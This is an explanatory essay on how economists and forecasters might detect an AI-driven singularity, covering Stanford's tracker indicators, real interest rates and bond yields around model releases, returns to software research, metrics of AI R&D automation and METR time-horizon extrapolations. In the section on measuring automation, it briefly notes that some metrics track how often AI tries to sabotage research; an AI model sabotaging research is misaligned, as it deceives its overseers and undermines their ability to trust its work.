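Nordhaus hoped his tests would become a running scoreboard. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) is an attempt at one. It follows 12 American indicators and updates them monthly. The lab first called it the Takeoff Tracker and now calls it the Transformation Tracker.

The lab kept the tests based on productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It left out hidden productivity growth because official accounts by definition do not include it, though the lab plans to add its own measure.

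It dropped the ratio of capital to output because a singularity could raise or lower it. Firms might accumulate machines before automation increases production much, which would raise the ratio. Later, each machine would produce more and more, which would lower it. In the simple model above, capital also rises relative to output at first if economists count a better computer as more capital, but output per machine eventually grows without limit.

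The lab added the growth of output, labour productivity, energy use and electricity generation, as well as the ten-year real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate. It also added two measures of who ultimately receives the money spent on a product. Part of the price of a phone goes to the manufacturer's workers and shareholders, part to those of its suppliers, and so on down the chain. If the share going to capital reached 100% along the whole chain, machines would be making both the product and the machines that make it, without human labour.

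To rate an indicator, the lab follows a fixed procedure:

1. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimates how long departures from the trend tend to last.
2. It simulates many possible histories after 2019, allowing for error in the fitted trend. The simulated values are centred on the trend's level in 2010.
3. It compares the indicator's average over the past year with the simulated averages. A result at or below the 20th percentile is contradictory evidence, one from the 80th up to the 95th is mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th is strong evidence. Everything else is neutral.

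In June 2026 the tracker had seven neutral indicators, three mild and two strong, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff". By the update of July 1, real interest rates had moved from neutral to mild:

| Rating, July 1, 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
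| Neutral | Growth of output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; both supply-chain measures of capital's share |
| Contradictory | None |

The two strong ratings are less dramatic than they sound because they use 2010 as the centre. A share that rose by a steady 0.3 percentage points a year from 1997 to 2026 would end 4.8 points above its 2010 level. If nearly all the simulated values lay within two points of the 2010 level, the share would earn a strong rating without ever speeding up. In its notes, the lab describes both strong indicators as continuing a historical upward trend.

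The lab made this choice deliberately and has a reasonable argument for it. An economy on its way to a singularity would show a long rise in capital's share, so a persistent rise is some evidence for one. But people who doubt that a singularity is coming also generally expect many trends from before 2010 to continue, so the continuation of those trends has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Counting the ratings has the same problem. If all 12 indicators had fluctuated around their 2010 levels, between two and three would be rated mild or strong by chance. Six have those ratings, but several of them overlap, and a slow drift towards a more computerised economy would explain most of them.

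Nordhaus was surprised to find that computing's share of equipment was falling. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), that share fell from 2000 until 2015 and has now recovered to the level of the early 2000s. Heavy investment in AI would produce such a reversal, but no singularity followed when the share was last at a similar level.

The neutral indicators include output growth and productivity growth, which come closest to measuring a singularity directly. A lasting jump in both would be hard to dismiss, but neither has shown one.

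The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also looks for earlier signs in payroll records from 25,000 firms, which it can break down by occupation and age. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Across all ages the difference is modest, with growth of 1.1% in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. Economists disagree about whether AI is responsible. The lab cites a Danish study that found the same age pattern but no connection with whether firms encouraged the use of AI, and another study that attributes the decline in junior hiring to remote work. Even if AI is the cause, a fall in the number of junior programmers would be evidence of ordinary automation, which could continue for decades without economic growth accelerating.

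### What interest rates should do

Investors who buy 30-year bonds have a reason to think about the distant future. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer later, or if they expect AI to kill everyone, so in either case borrowers would have to offer them higher rates.

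In the simplest version of the theory,

*r* = ρ + *m* + θ*g*

where *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people discount the future out of impatience, *m* is the yearly risk of extinction and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. The remaining term, θ, is the curvature of utility, or how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they become richer. Chow and colleagues fold *m* into ρ, but separating the two makes the effect of extinction risk easier to see.

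In an example from Chow and colleagues, ρ is 1% and θ is 1. With growth of 1% a year and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 2%, roughly normal for a rich country. With growth of 30%, it is 31%. If growth stays at 1% but people come to believe there is a 3% yearly risk of extinction, the rate is about 5%. In the data they used for an early version of the argument, real rates had never gone above 5%. The American 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. Their original post suggested that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly underestimating it.

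The 31% figure assumes that everyone is certain of an explosion, and a small chance of one raises real rates far less. If investors see a 10% chance that growth will jump to 30% in 20 years, and expect 1% growth otherwise, the 30-year real rate is about 2.3% with the same values of ρ and θ.

| Chance that 30% growth starts in 20 years | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
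| 50% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

A bond's price depends on the average value of its repayment over all possible futures. If growth explodes, the repayment will be worth almost nothing to an owner who has become rich. But a 10% chance of that can reduce the price by only about a tenth, which is a small change in the yearly rate when spread over 30 years. Low real rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a group are not confident of an early singularity, but they do little to show that investors give it less than a 10% chance.

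Investors may not be well informed about AI. Someone who foresees a singularity can bet on higher rates, but the bet pays only when other investors come to agree with her, and she may lose money for years before they do. If she expects extinction, a profit is not much use to her. Chow and colleagues point out that the signal can hold even if households are completely short-sighted, as long as the people trading in financial markets are not. The signal then depends on whether bond traders know more about AI than everyone else, which the theory does not guarantee.

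Real interest rates have risen since 2022. Poleg charts American yields up to August 2026 in *5- and 10-year real interest rates* and finds them well above the near-zero levels of the 2010s. The theory predicts a rise, but rates also respond to many other things. Obstfeld, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, lists larger government deficits, geopolitical tension and deglobalisation as possible causes, alongside potential productivity gains from AI. Any of these could raise rates even if no singularity were coming.

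The historical link between growth and interest rates is also less firm than the formula suggests. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds from several countries and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries, and found that higher expected growth goes with higher real rates. Hamilton et al. (2016) had found some evidence of the same relationship, but it depended on which countries and years were included. Chow and colleagues think that earlier work used crude estimates of expected inflation, and their own measure is probably better. Still, both studies cover growth of a few per cent a year, and the argument depends on the relationship holding at 30%.

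In theory, there are several exceptions. Greater uncertainty makes people save as a precaution, which lowers interest rates. If AI creates valuable new products, an extra dollar may be worth as much to people after they become rich as it was before, so the prospect of wealth would not discourage saving. The same is true if people care only about how much they have compared with their neighbours. Chow and colleagues discuss all of these exceptions and note that the last two would not change the effect of extinction risk on rates.

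The effect on interest rates may depend even more on who gets rich. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, who models an economy in which households differ. In his model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the risk-free interest rate falls almost to zero. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) reached the opposite result with a different model, in which each household's wealth when AI arrives determines how much AI labour it will control. Households compete to build wealth beforehand, and this drives rates up. Nordhaus wrote that real rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated. The Stanford tracker counts a rise in real rates as evidence of transformation, but Nordhaus and the first of Maresca's models predict a fall.

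Share prices are no easier to interpret. Chow and colleagues explain that faster growth would raise companies' future profits, while higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today. Fear of extinction would also lower share prices. A stock-market boom could therefore mean that investors expect a singularity, or only that they expect a few technology companies to make large profits.

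### Bond yields around new AI models

A more direct approach is to study how bond investors respond to AI news. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined US government bond yields around major AI model releases. A bond's yield is the annual return it offers at its current price, so the yield falls when the price rises. MIT Sloan reported on a first version of the study, which covered 15 release dates. The July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

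Long-term bond yields fell after AI releases. At some maturities the average decline was more than a tenth of a percentage point and lasted about six weeks. To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared it with the changes in yields around 5,000 sets of random dates. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, a result as extreme as theirs had about a 4% probability of arising by chance, after adjusting for the number of different bonds tested. For a window of 30 days, the probability was 13%. A second test, which makes weaker assumptions about how AI companies time their releases, gave 8% and 15%. The effect is probably real, but 30 release dates within three years are too few and too close together to establish it firmly.

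In the standard theory, a fall in yields means that investors have become less hopeful about growth or less worried about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome here means human extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters.

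This is hard to reconcile with another of their results. They sorted the releases by whether the median forecast date for general AI on Metaculus, a public prediction platform, moved closer or further away. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that brought the date closer and changed little around the other 13. It would be strange for investors to respond to unexpectedly fast AI progress by expecting a poorer or more ordinary future.

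Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations. AI may shift wealth away from the households that buy safe bonds, as in Maresca's later model, so that those households expect to be poorer even though the economy grows faster. The gains may go to rich people who save most of their income and want safe investments. Or investors may expect AI to improve the government's finances, which would make its bonds safer. These explanations cannot be told apart with the data. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, finds that yields fall when a company releases a model that it keeps under its control, but rise when a company publishes a model for anyone to download.

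The study is reasonable evidence that investors think AI could affect the whole economy, since they reprice bonds that have no direct connection with AI companies. But if economists cannot say whether yields should rise or fall as a singularity approaches, a change in yields cannot serve as a warning sign.

### How much warning the economy would give

Nordhaus thought people would have time to adapt, because an economic singularity was far off and "will flash warning signals". This is true in his model, where the quality of information capital improves at a constant rate and the effects build up over decades as this capital replaces other inputs throughout the economy. An observer would have plenty of notice as capital's share climbed from 40% to 80%.

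An intelligence explosion that began inside a few AI companies would change the part of the model that he held constant. AI would speed up AI development before it affected most of the economy. Official statistics might not capture even that speedup, because national accounts generally value research that a firm does for its own use at cost. If the same budget suddenly produced ten times as much progress, measured output would barely change.

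The effects would reach the statistics once the companies sold better products and customers found uses for them. If the AI industry makes up 0.5% of the economy and doubles in a year, it adds half a percentage point to economic growth, which is well within the range of an ordinary good year. Detection is also slow because the first estimate of American output comes out about a month after each quarter ends, and the Stanford tracker averages its indicators over a year. A surge that began three months ago makes up only a quarter of that average. An intelligence explosion that took only months could be over before the productivity indicators left the neutral category.

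Spending on chips and power stations should rise before output does, since developers have to build data centres before they can use them. The mild ratings for computing equipment and electricity therefore matter more in practice than the neutral rating for output. But companies would build the same data centres even if they were wrong about AI, so these indicators are prone to false alarms. They could also miss an explosion driven by better software running on computers companies already own.

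Financial markets react fastest. In the bond study, yields began to move before the models came out, possibly because some outside experts had already tried them. According to a July note from the Federal Reserve (2026), financial markets have responded strongly to news about AI, but figures on output and employment show limited signs of a broad transformation. This gap could close if the economy catches up or if investors lose their enthusiasm. Investors can react only to what they know or guess, so if a company kept a breakthrough in automated research secret, bond prices might not move until the company announced it or somebody leaked it.

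Calm economic statistics are therefore much more reassuring about some kinds of singularity than about others. If AI has to spread through offices and factories before growth can take off, flat productivity figures are good evidence that the take-off has not begun. But if the decisive change happens first in a few research departments, the figures would look much the same a year beforehand as they would if no change were coming. Anyone who wants earlier notice has to find out what those departments are doing.

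## Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

Many forecasters watch the research departments of AI companies for early signs of a singularity, partly because they expect AI to automate work there sooner than most other work. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that AI research is mostly digital and that many of its results are easy to measure. AI companies also have more data on their own work than anyone else has, and automating that work would give them a large advantage over competitors.

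Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished training can use the same chips to run many copies. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now. Even if software kept improving only at its current pace, this AI workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

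Discoveries tend to get harder once people have made the easy ones, so adding researchers does not guarantee faster progress. Whether AI research would keep accelerating depends on how much harder discoveries get.

### Returns to software research

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month on a fixed set of chips. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18. The three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If the doublings instead require 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, the model reaches infinite efficiency after 8 months. Research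 gets harder in both cases, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

The usual measure of this balance is the returns to software research, *r*, the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the relevant research done to date. Software quality doubles when AI can do twice as much useful thinking on the same chips, either because twice as many copies can run or because each copy is correspondingly more capable.

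To double software quality once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. If AI does all the research and the amount of computing power is fixed, the previous doubling has also doubled the workforce, so

time for a doubling = time for the previous doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.8, each takes about 1.19 times as long, and progress slows. The table starts with an assumed first doubling time of one month.

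| *r* | Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | Time needed, relative to the previous doubling | Total time for 12 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 | 1.19 | 37 months |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 7 months |
| 1.9 | 1.44 | 0.72 | 3.5 months |

Twelve doublings multiply software quality by about 4,000, so a small difference in *r* around 1 eventually matters a great deal, but it is much harder to see at the start. The first three doublings take 2.7 months if *r* is 1.2 and 3.6 months if it is 0.8. Even in the slower case, software would improve 64-fold within a year, before the slowdown became severe.

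The formula also ignores that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of research, because they duplicate one another's work and compete for chips to run experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) accounts for this by multiplying the exponent by *p*, the number of times the pace of research doubles when the workforce doubles. Its median guess for *p* is 0.3, which changes the multipliers from 0.89 and 1.19 to 0.97 and 1.05. Progress still accelerates only if *r* is above 1, but more gradually. Twelve doublings would take about 10 months with an *r* of 1.2 and 16 months with an *r* of 0.8.

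### Estimates of *r*

Nobody can yet measure *r* for research done entirely by AI. Researchers estimate it from human research instead, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of people working on it has grown. The best data are for computer vision. Eth and Davidson report an estimate by Epoch AI of 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software were:

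- 0.8 for computer chess
- 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation
- 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data
- 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic puzzle

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 1.25 as a typical value of *r*. Chan, Winter and colleagues rely on a later analysis by Ho and Whitfill, which gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared.

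Most of these estimates are above 1, but they have the same weaknesses. A count of researchers is weak evidence of how good they are, and chess programs may be a poor guide to language models. The estimates also come from years when researchers' computing power was growing, which may explain some of the improvement in software. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the evidence available in 2024 as inconclusive.

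Forethought's later paper shows how much judgement it takes to turn such data into a forecast. It starts from the computer-vision estimate and adjusts it five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
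| With fixed computing power, the number of experiments would grow more slowly | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer find easy improvements at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns will probably worsen by 2030 | 1.2 |

Forethought puts *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with about a 60% chance that it is above 1, which would mean progress accelerates at first. The adjustments behind the final estimate of 1.2 are sensible, but several are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1. Without the first adjustment, which doubled the estimate to account for more capable models, the final figure would have been below 1, so the 60% is best treated as an informed guess.

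Even if *r* starts above 1, it must eventually fall, since a fixed set of chips cannot become infinitely capable. Forethought guesses that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI takes over all AI research, and that *r* would decline along the way. Its simulations give about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten.

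### Whether a shortage of computing power would stop the acceleration

AI systems that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as to think of them. If experiments are scarce, millions of these AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. In their baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so extra AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. Their alternative model allows for experiments that have to grow along with the largest AI models. Its elasticity is almost zero, so extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more chips.

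The main question is therefore how much a developer can learn from small experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more experiments. But Chan, Winter and colleagues caution that developers may learn little from small experiments about what works at much larger scales, and they regard the evidence on computing power as mixed.

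AI researchers' guesses fall between the two models. Forethought cites interviews in which researchers thought that having a tenth as much computing power would slow their progress by 40%. If computing power and labour were useless without each other, the same cut would slow progress by 90%. But the researchers were imagining the same number of people with fewer chips, whereas an intelligence explosion would combine the same number of chips with perhaps a thousand times as many researchers, a situation nobody has experienced.

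Training time could be another bottleneck. The longest training runs take three months or more, and a new generation of AI cannot help with research until it is trained. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. In an example from Eth and Davidson, a thirtyfold gain in efficiency lets a company train a model three times as fast while still using ten times as much effective computing power. Developers can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Neither method has yet been tested over months of accelerating progress.

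These arguments assume a constant supply of chips, which simplifies the analysis but is unlikely. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add two feedback loops. Advances in one research field help others, and a richer economy can pay for more research. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. An *r* slightly below 1 for software would not rule out an explosion, because hardware and investment could supply the missing feedback.

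### CSET's ladder of research tasks

The value of *r* matters most once AI does nearly all AI research. To judge how close that is, Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks on a ladder, roughly in order of how difficult they seem to automate:

1. **Software and hardware engineering**, such as writing and debugging code, managing computing clusters and designing chips.
2. **Conducting experiments**, including gathering and analysing the data.
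3. **Ideation**, such as proposing experiments and working out what their results mean.
4. **Strategy and leadership**, which includes choosing a research direction and coordinating a whole programme of experiments.

In January 2026 there were several tests of AI's ability to do engineering and a few of its ability to conduct experiments, but Toner and colleagues knew of none for ideation or leadership. A realistic test of leadership would need a company's code, data and records of past experiments. Companies keep these secret, and if they published them, the material could end up in the training data of the models being tested. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI moves from one level to the next, since this may give some idea of when it will reach the highest level.

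AI has not climbed the ladder strictly in order. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, AI systems can in some situations predict better than human experts which research ideas will work, a task that belongs to ideation, the third rung. Yet GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which belong to engineering, the first rung, and which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. If AI reaches part of the third rung before finishing the first, the time between rungs is hard to define and even harder to extrapolate.

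Tests also leave out much of what makes real research difficult. Toner and colleagues want better measures of "messy" tasks, which have vague goals, require a lot of background knowledge or depend on other people. They also value METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI can complete. Progress on such tests can come before automation because an AI system must be able to do a task before a company can rely on it.

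Toner and colleagues also list seven signs to look for inside AI companies:

- **Research spending.** A company that gives more computing power to experiments designed by AI presumably trusts AI's scientific judgement more.
- **Employment.** Dismissing junior research engineers while hiring research scientists would suggest that the company expects to automate engineering first.
- **Delegated tasks.** Useful measures include how often people have to intervene, and how many improvements would earn an AI system first authorship if it were a person.
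- **The work left to people.** New kinds of human task would point to the expanding-pie model.
- **Unreleased models.** A longer gap between internal use and public release could mean that a company is keeping its best research tools to itself.
- **The pace of research.** Companies can track how much computing power they need to reach a fixed level of performance.
- **Researchers' impressions.** The people doing the work may notice changes that nobody has thought to measure.

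Unlike tests, these signs reflect real use, but they tend to lag because they describe automation that has already begun. Employment could lag badly, since a company might stop giving its engineers important work months before it stopped employing them.

### Measuring the extent of automation and the pace of progress

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) turns ideas like these into 14 metrics. Four of them, such as how often AI tries to sabotage research, concern only human oversight. The other ten concern the extent of automation or the pace of progress, and the table lists the seven most useful for detecting an acceleration.

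| Metric | Possible sign that AI is taking over research | What else could explain it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research evaluations | AI scores higher on tasks such as reproducing a paper | The answers were in its training data | Leads |
| Trials of AI against humans | AI alone beats people, or people working with AI | The tasks suit machines, or the people lack expertise | Leads |
| Computing efficiency | The computing power needed for a given score falls faster | Larger training runs or better data | Lags |
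| Researchers' time | People write less code and spend more time directing AI | New company priorities | Lags |
| Headcount | The company needs fewer researchers | Less funding or a new strategy | Lags |
| Use of computing power | More of it runs AI for internal research | Weaker demand from customers | Lags |
| Capital's share of research spending | More of the budget goes to computing | Larger training runs or dearer chips | Lags |

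Trials are more informative than ordinary tests because they show whether a person supervising AI does better than AI alone. If AI does just as well alone, a company has less reason to keep the supervisor involved. Trials are expensive because skilled researchers must spend hours or days on set tasks, and results from different years may not be comparable if the participants differ.

Computing efficiency comes closest to measuring the pace of progress directly. If reaching a given test score takes half as much computing power as it did a year ago, efficiency has doubled. An acceleration would shorten the doubling time, but nobody knows the earlier doubling time precisely. Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch estimate that training efficiency for language models doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months. A new doubling time of 7 months would be a twofold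 acceleration if the old figure was 14, but no acceleration if it was 7.

Efficiency can also appear to rise when researchers have discovered nothing new, because some methods help more at larger scales. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. A company could therefore record a rapid gain in efficiency just by buying more chips and using a method it already had.

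Capital's share of research spending is easy to calculate, but it can rise for reasons other than automation. Suppose a company spends $4 billion on computing for research and $1 billion on everything else, so the share is 80%. If it doubles its computing budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 89% even though AI has taken over no additional work. Data on how the company uses its chips would help show whether automation is behind the rise. A shift towards running AI agents for its own researchers would point to automation, especially if use by outside customers was not growing as quickly.

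Headcount may rise even as AI takes over more of the research. While some tasks still need people, AI can make each person's work more valuable, so companies may hire more researchers until shortly before they need hardly any. How researchers spend their time is a better guide at that stage, because it can show that they have moved from writing code to checking it even if nobody has lost a job.

Because of Amdahl's law, research progress also does not rise linearly with automation. Automating 95% of the work makes research at most 20 times as fast, while automating 99% raises the limit to 100 times. Those last four percentage points would hardly be visible on a chart of automation, yet they add more to the maximum speed than the first 95 do. For this reason, Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together.

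### What the companies report

Most of the current figures come from the companies themselves. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite 50% as the AI-written share of new code at Google. The companies may count AI-written code differently, so the gap between the two percentages is not a reliable measure of which company has automated more.

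Programming is also only part of research. If it takes up 40% of researchers' time and AI does 80% of it instantly, AI saves 32% of their time, which makes research about 1.5 times as fast. The true gain could be smaller, because someone has to check the code, or larger, if AI also helps with other tasks.

Anthropic's newer measure covers research more broadly. It is the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figures depend on how accurately AI can assess AI's work. If the 26% represents working time, handing that work to AI would speed up research by at most 35%, even if AI did it instantly. AI also assists with much of the remaining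 work, which could increase the speedup.

The increase from 1% to 26% in five months is striking even if the exact figures are doubtful. It is some evidence for faster automation, because someone who expected AI to remain a coding assistant for many years should have found such a rise surprising. Extrapolating the trend to 100% would be unwise, though, since companies presumably delegate the easiest and best-defined work first.

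Anthropic's safety policy has a separate threshold for whether automation is speeding up AI progress as a whole. Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe it as compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The acceleration must be sustained, and as of September 2026 Anthropic had not met the threshold. METR estimated that development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, which is close to the threshold, but the true rate could be above or below it.

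OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had achieved an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the company's research priorities. According to Help Net Security's report on the announcement, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

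Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes a chart from the same period that shows daily spending on coding agents for the median OpenAI researcher. It was near zero in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that the jump began when employees gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers use these agents heavily, but it doesn't measure the value of the agents' work.

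### Checks on the companies' claims

AI companies have reason to exaggerate how much of their research is automated if they want to attract investors, and to understate it if they fear regulation. This makes outside tests valuable, but few exist. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A later run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

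Chan, Winter and colleagues cite a more favourable example, an automated system that generated research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually set a lower standard than the main conference, and one accepted paper does not show how often the system succeeds. The two studies are consistent if AI has largely mastered the engineering but only occasionally produces worthwhile research. Two questions are too few to be sure, and newer models may do better.

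In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's chart of performance on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, researchers have been spending far more on agents without the agents getting correspondingly better at those tasks. This could happen if agents are taking on many more tasks of roughly the same difficulty. That would make researchers more productive, but it would be weak evidence that AI is approaching full automation of research.

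A high level of automation does not necessarily mean a strong feedback loop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and eight other economists try to measure the loop. They look for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI can keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in human labour, training computing power or other outside inputs. They criticise the common assumption that full automation is enough to cause this.

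Their method estimates each link in the loop and combines the estimates. One link is how much software improvements raise AI's abilities, and another is how much greater abilities speed up the search for more software improvements. In a note on the paper, two of the economists, who work at METR (2026), say the second link is the most uncertain. They call their numerical estimates very loose and a first draft. They consider shortages of data, computing power and experiments, and find none severe enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

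Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, draw on this work to conclude that productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. The available evidence, including Anthropic's own test, fits well with the conclusion that gains have not yet reached that level. Their claim that gains are probably approaching it is less secure, because it depends on the link that the economists find hardest to estimate.

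Observers may also miss the change when it happens. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research in a single number, similar to the reproduction number of a disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. The number can pass 1 before progress looks faster, just as an epidemic can begin with a handful of cases. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, if companies keep adding chips and staff.

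To estimate the feedback directly, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI agents, and how much progress results. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this information, and the METR economists have published a list of the data they would like companies to release. With several years of these figures, researchers could check whether doubling research effort still more than doubled software quality. They now know that Anthropic's AI leads about a quarter of the company's research, but not how much sooner the next model will arrive as a result.

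## Dates from extrapolated trends

The usual way to turn readings like these into a date is to extend a trend. A forecaster chooses something to measure, decides how it grows, and picks a threshold at which the milestone is supposed to arrive. If growth is exponential,

time to the milestone = log₂(threshold / present value) × doubling time

If a quantity grows exponentially, the number of doublings it still needs to reach a threshold is the base-2 logarithm of the threshold divided by its current value. Forecasters who start from the same data can predict dates years apart because they disagree about the threshold, the doubling time or whether growth is exponential.

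### From 12 hours to a working year

Many AI forecasts start from METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the leading models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 update gives a doubling time of 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

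Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The table shows when the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours), counting from the model's release.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 3.8 | 338 days (January 2027) | 498 days (June 2027) | 745 days (February 2028) |
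| Working year | 7.4 | 657 days (November 2027) | 967 days (September 2028) | 1,447 days (January 2030) |

The dates span three years. At the middle rate, raising the task-length threshold from a month to a year adds 469 days. Going from the fastest rate to the slowest adds 407 days with the month threshold and 790 with the year threshold, because the longer threshold requires more doublings and each takes longer at the slower rate. The slowest rate makes the wait 2.2 times as long as the fastest, and the year threshold makes it 1.9 times as long as the month threshold, so the two choices contribute about equally here. More data can narrow the range of rates, but it can't settle the threshold, because nobody has seen how long a task AI must handle before a company could do without its engineers.

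Horizons have recently grown faster than the slowest of the three rates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra describes a forecast she made in January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks. In November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Astra came out in September, seven months after Opus 4.6. Going from 12 hours to 40 in that time means one doubling about every 120 days, though the comparison is rough because METR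 changed its tasks in between.

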